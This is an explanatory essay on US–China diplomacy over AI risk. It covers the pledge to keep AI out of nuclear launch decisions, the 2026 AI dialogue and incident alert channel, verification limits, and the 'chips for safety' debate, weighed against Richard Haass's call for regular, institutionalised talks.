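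Brookings suggests that an AI system trained on the military doctrine of the time might well have misjudged the alarm. But a good system might have recognised the reflections, which the Soviet sensors could not, and a more obedient officer might have passed the alarm on. Brookings accepts that AI could sometimes show more restraint than people. The case therefore supports checking every warning independently more than it supports keeping AI out of warning systems altogether.

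### Was the statement worth a year of negotiation?

Many people thought it was obvious that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Before the Woodside summit, Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to that. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unlikely to hand such power to anyone or anything else, and gives China's command structure as an example. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of AI controlling nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

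MacCarthy and Schonander add that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. The governments negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each already had.

The danger has some basis in history. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system to transmit a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step, but the system shows that a government afraid of a surprise attack may automate more than one would expect.

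The complaint that nobody can verify the statement is harder to answer. Sullivan accepts that counting missiles is easier than working out everything an algorithm can do. Kimball points out that there are no agreed definitions or means of holding anyone to account. Haass's proposed rules for the wider relationship have the same problem.

Sullivan argues that the agreement was much harder to get than it looked. He writes that it took more than a year, that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China had to depart from Russia's position to agree. He negotiated the statement and has reason to present it favourably, but other evidence supports his account. A reporter in Lima reminded him that China had refused that autumn to sign a Seoul conference document that also ruled out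 AI in nuclear launches. The Americans had also dropped their own clause in 2023 because other countries would not accept it.

This shows that the statement was hard to obtain, but not whether it was useful. Sullivan told the reporters that it was a foundation for further work on nuclear risk. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites it as a sign that the two countries share an interest in avoiding accidental war and could agree on other measures, such as human involvement in early-warning systems. According to a Lawfare podcast, Trump has not withdrawn it as far as anyone knows. But Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the nuclear powers had still not held sustained discussions on how to put the principle into practice.

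The Woodside promise did poorly on Haass's test during Biden's term. It led to one unproductive meeting and one sentence, and there is no public evidence that either government changed a weapon system or a procedure as a result. A more generous reader could count the sentence as action, because China had declined to endorse the same idea weeks earlier. That seems fair as a judgement of the diplomacy, but the sentence does not reduce the danger of a false alarm.

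### Haass on nuclear danger

Haass does not appear to have said anything publicly about keeping AI out of nuclear decisions. He has written about nuclear weapons more generally, including in an October 2022 column in the Taipei Times. The column does not mention AI. In it, he worried that more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, that the taboo against using them was fading, and that Vladimir Putin's threats over Ukraine would set a precedent if they worked. He wrote that "[d]eterrence and responsible custodianship cannot be assumed."

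These are mainly fears about what leaders will choose to do, and the Lima statement leaves that choice entirely to them. Haass would probably still welcome it, because he tends to accept partial measures. In the same column he proposed limiting North Korea's arsenal in return for lighter sanctions, with full disarmament as a distant goal.

Haass also credited arms control talks with limiting the American and Soviet arsenals, and limits on the number of weapons are easier to check than a promise about software. He wanted Washington to tell Russia that it was ready to discuss a new round of limits before the New START treaty expired in February 2026, and he wanted the agenda to cover whether to include China. According to Kimball, the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since the treaty expired, and China still has no agreement with the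 United States that limits its arsenal.

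## Why does Haass want regular talks with China, and could they work for AI?

Haass wants senior American and Chinese officials to meet regularly. On 12 June 2026 he told the Caixin summer summit in Hong Kong, by video link, that the relationship needs to be "institutionalised and regularised", and that meetings should be routine rather than "news", Nurmamat reported. According to Caixin, the Chinese news group that hosted the summit, he also called the US–China relationship the most important bilateral relationship of the present period.

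Haass also described diplomacy as "simply" another instrument of foreign policy and national security, which governments should use more regularly. This view explains much of what he has said about China. A government that treats meetings as rewards will cancel them to punish bad behaviour, roughly as Washington did after the balloon incident of 2023. If meetings are an instrument, a government that cancels one mostly loses a chance to find out what happened and say what it wants.

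Haass seems to have said little about AI. He called for closer cooperation on it and other new technologies, and said that greater transparency was essential to avoid a downturn in relations. Nurmamat paraphrases these points without quoting him, so it is hard to know how specific he was. Transparency could mean anything from announcing a new policy in advance to letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

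Institutionalised diplomacy means that standing bodies meet on a fixed schedule, whatever the state of relations. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials met at least twice a year to discuss whether each country was keeping to its arms control agreements. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Because the meetings were already scheduled, neither government had to ask for one and risk looking weak.

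### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two governments held no formal talks on AI risks in 2025. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese announcement gave no agenda, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists.

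Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two official accounts of the Beijing summit and found that both governments claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it, with Washington promoting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine. When Haass spoke in Hong Kong four weeks after the summit, nobody outside the governments knew what the AI dialogue would cover.

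By September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to Sedensky's Associated Press report *Bessent* (2026).

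The Americans had also planned to discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the alert system.

It accepted within a week. During Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the "next round" in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and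 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though Xinhua continued to use "AI".

During the same visit, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which is close to what Haass asked for in 2020. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the Chinese statement was light on details and the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

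Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

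BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. This is doubtful, since Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement, and ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

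It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. A column in Caixin on 24 November still listed it as scheduled for that month, and neither government seems to have announced a result by early December. Officials may have counted their exchanges in Shenzhen as that round, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

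This would be their fourth meeting of the year. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent called the meetings "historic in their frequency" and said that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Haass could welcome the frequency but should worry about the reliance on a personal relationship, because contacts that depend on two men getting along may stop when they quarrel or one leaves office.

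Regular talks are better established on trade, which has a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level and military contacts in September suggested an effort to make stability more durable. That effort has made little progress on AI, where the dialogue has no published timetable beyond November.

### What regular talks could do

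Suppose criminals steal an AI model from an American company and use it to break into the computers of a Chinese electricity supplier. Chinese investigators find traces of American software and suspect the American government. If American officials quickly tell their Chinese counterparts about the theft and describe how the model gets into networks, Chinese engineers can close the gaps, and Chinese leaders have a reason not to retaliate.

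This can go wrong at several points. The company has to notice the theft and tell its government. Officials in Washington then have to decide the incident is serious enough to report to China. They may hesitate, because American spies can no longer use a software weakness once China has been told about it. A Chinese official then has to receive the message, believe it and reach someone with authority to act.

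EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither who would staff the channel nor what would happen after an alert has been made public. Regular meetings suit these questions because officials could agree on what counts as serious, practise with invented incidents and get to know the people who would answer. Leaders can announce a channel at a single summit but probably can't make it work there, which is a good argument for Haass's approach.

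Talks could also help the governments compare their assessments of risk. Bessent expected them to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In his Caixin column, Gilad Abiri suggests they also discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Former American officials argue that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), and the Chinese would also learn about America's.

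Finding the right people is a more mundane difficulty. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has a structure that combines the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security. A senior diplomat may not understand what a test measures, and the expert who can explain it may be unable to promise anything. A standing body could bring the same specialists and officials together each time, so they would not have to start over at every meeting.

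Neither government wants a terrorist group to use AI to help make a biological weapon, so threats from third parties look like the easiest subject for talks. But Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to download. An agreement to keep the most dangerous models from criminals would have to restrict publication, and the companies that compete by giving their models away would lose the most. Beijing might well suspect that Washington wanted to protect American companies that sell access to their models.

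Haass especially wants talks to continue during a crisis, but China has a poor record of doing this. Beijing cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and it suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing uses meetings as rewards and punishments at least as readily as Washington does. A fixed schedule helps only if both governments keep to it during disputes.

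An incident channel might last longer than a ministerial dialogue because junior officials can run it without publicity. The two governments could also agree in writing that neither will suspend it over an unrelated dispute. Beijing could break that promise, but it would lose warnings that protect its own networks.

### What they could not do without verification

Talks can work without trust when a government can check what the other side says or loses little if the other side cheats. They are much less effective when cheating is advantageous and hard to detect.

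| Possible agreement | Reason to cheat | How the other government could check |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of serious incidents | To hide an embarrassing failure | Look for effects on its own networks |
| Share testing methods | To keep the best methods secret | Try the methods on its own models |
| Keep dangerous models from criminals | To help companies that publish models | Watch for published models, though stolen ones are harder to trace |
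| Limit the size of training runs | To get ahead in AI | Count chips and inspect data centres |

The last of these would do the most to slow a race, but it would also need the most intrusive checks. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the machines or their records. Companies would worry about exposing their trade secrets, and armed forces would worry about exposing their plans.

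Haass's call for transparency does not solve this. A transparent government still chooses what to show, so the other government needs verification to find out what its rival would prefer to hide. Bessent also called for transparency in September, when he said that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". Transparency is a sensible aim for an alert channel, but it would not be enough for a limit on either country's most advanced models.

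### Other proposals for talks

Some authors at the Council on Foreign Relations favour narrow talks combined with maximum pressure on China. This would let Washington hold talks without giving up its lead in chips. But Beijing may see little reason to help a government that is trying to hold it back in everything else, although a warning about a shared danger could still be worth having.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes limited cooperation without trust. He accepts that past talks earned scepticism but thinks the United States and China still have something to discuss. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) similarly write in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries are not ready to slow down but have plenty to talk about. This is the most achievable of the proposals, but it would do little to slow the race, so it will disappoint anyone who thinks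 the main danger comes from how fast both countries are developing AI.

Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council, favours an agreement more like arms control, which could reduce the pressure on each country to take risks to stay ahead. But with AI there may not be enough time to develop ways of verifying such an agreement. Missiles are easier to check than software, and the superpowers still needed decades to get from satellite photographs to inspectors at the bases.

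Haass has not chosen between these proposals in his published remarks on China, but he is probably closest to Singer, since he expects lasting rivalry and modest results. He has complained about a policy of denial, so he is unlikely to support maximum pressure. His doubts about a grand joint plan on climate change suggest that he would be wary of one on AI.

Unlike the others, Haass cares less about the subject of the talks than about whether they happen regularly. His proposal is therefore rather thin, since well-run meetings could still discuss the wrong things. It is also compatible with any of the other proposals, since even an arms control treaty would need a standing body to deal with complaints, as the American–Soviet treaties did.

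### Would Beijing use the talks to get chips?

Critics of AI talks with Beijing suspect that China will use AI safety to get relief from export controls. Chinese negotiators did press for such relief in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026 the Chinese Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in trade talks makes it easier to bring up chips. Washington has also encouraged the link by having its tariff negotiators lead its side of the AI talks.

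The most direct such bargain is "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease controls on advanced AI chips if China committed to stronger safety measures. Supporters could argue that China needs a reason to accept burdensome limits and that chips are one of the few things the United States can offer. Singer rejects the idea, as the United States did in 2024.

He seems right to reject it. A chip keeps working after its buyer has broken a promise, and Washington would struggle to find out whether a Chinese laboratory had really changed its safety practices. More chips would also let China train more powerful models, so the deal could add to the danger it was meant to reduce. Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying the chips that Trump has already offered, so it might not concede much to get more of them. Renting out computing power instead would be safer because Washington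 could cut off access, but it would first have to detect a broken promise.

Talks can go ahead without that bargain, because chips can be left off the agenda. Greer said the New York meeting had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, although Stanciuc notes that Beijing has long wanted to reopen that subject. China nevertheless agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel days later. In November, the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Xi still called for coordination on AI safety.

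This is good evidence that Beijing will talk without getting chips in return, but weaker evidence that it will accept more demanding terms, since a dialogue and an alert channel commit it to very little. Chips also remain on the wider agenda. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. The two presidents could still bargain over them in private.

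The greater risk may be that an American president gives up export controls to keep a summit friendly. This is plausible because Trump suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the 2025 trade truce, although he did it for trade and not for AI safety. Routine meetings could reduce the temptation, because a president who expects officials to meet again in three months whatever happens has less need to show a success from each meeting.
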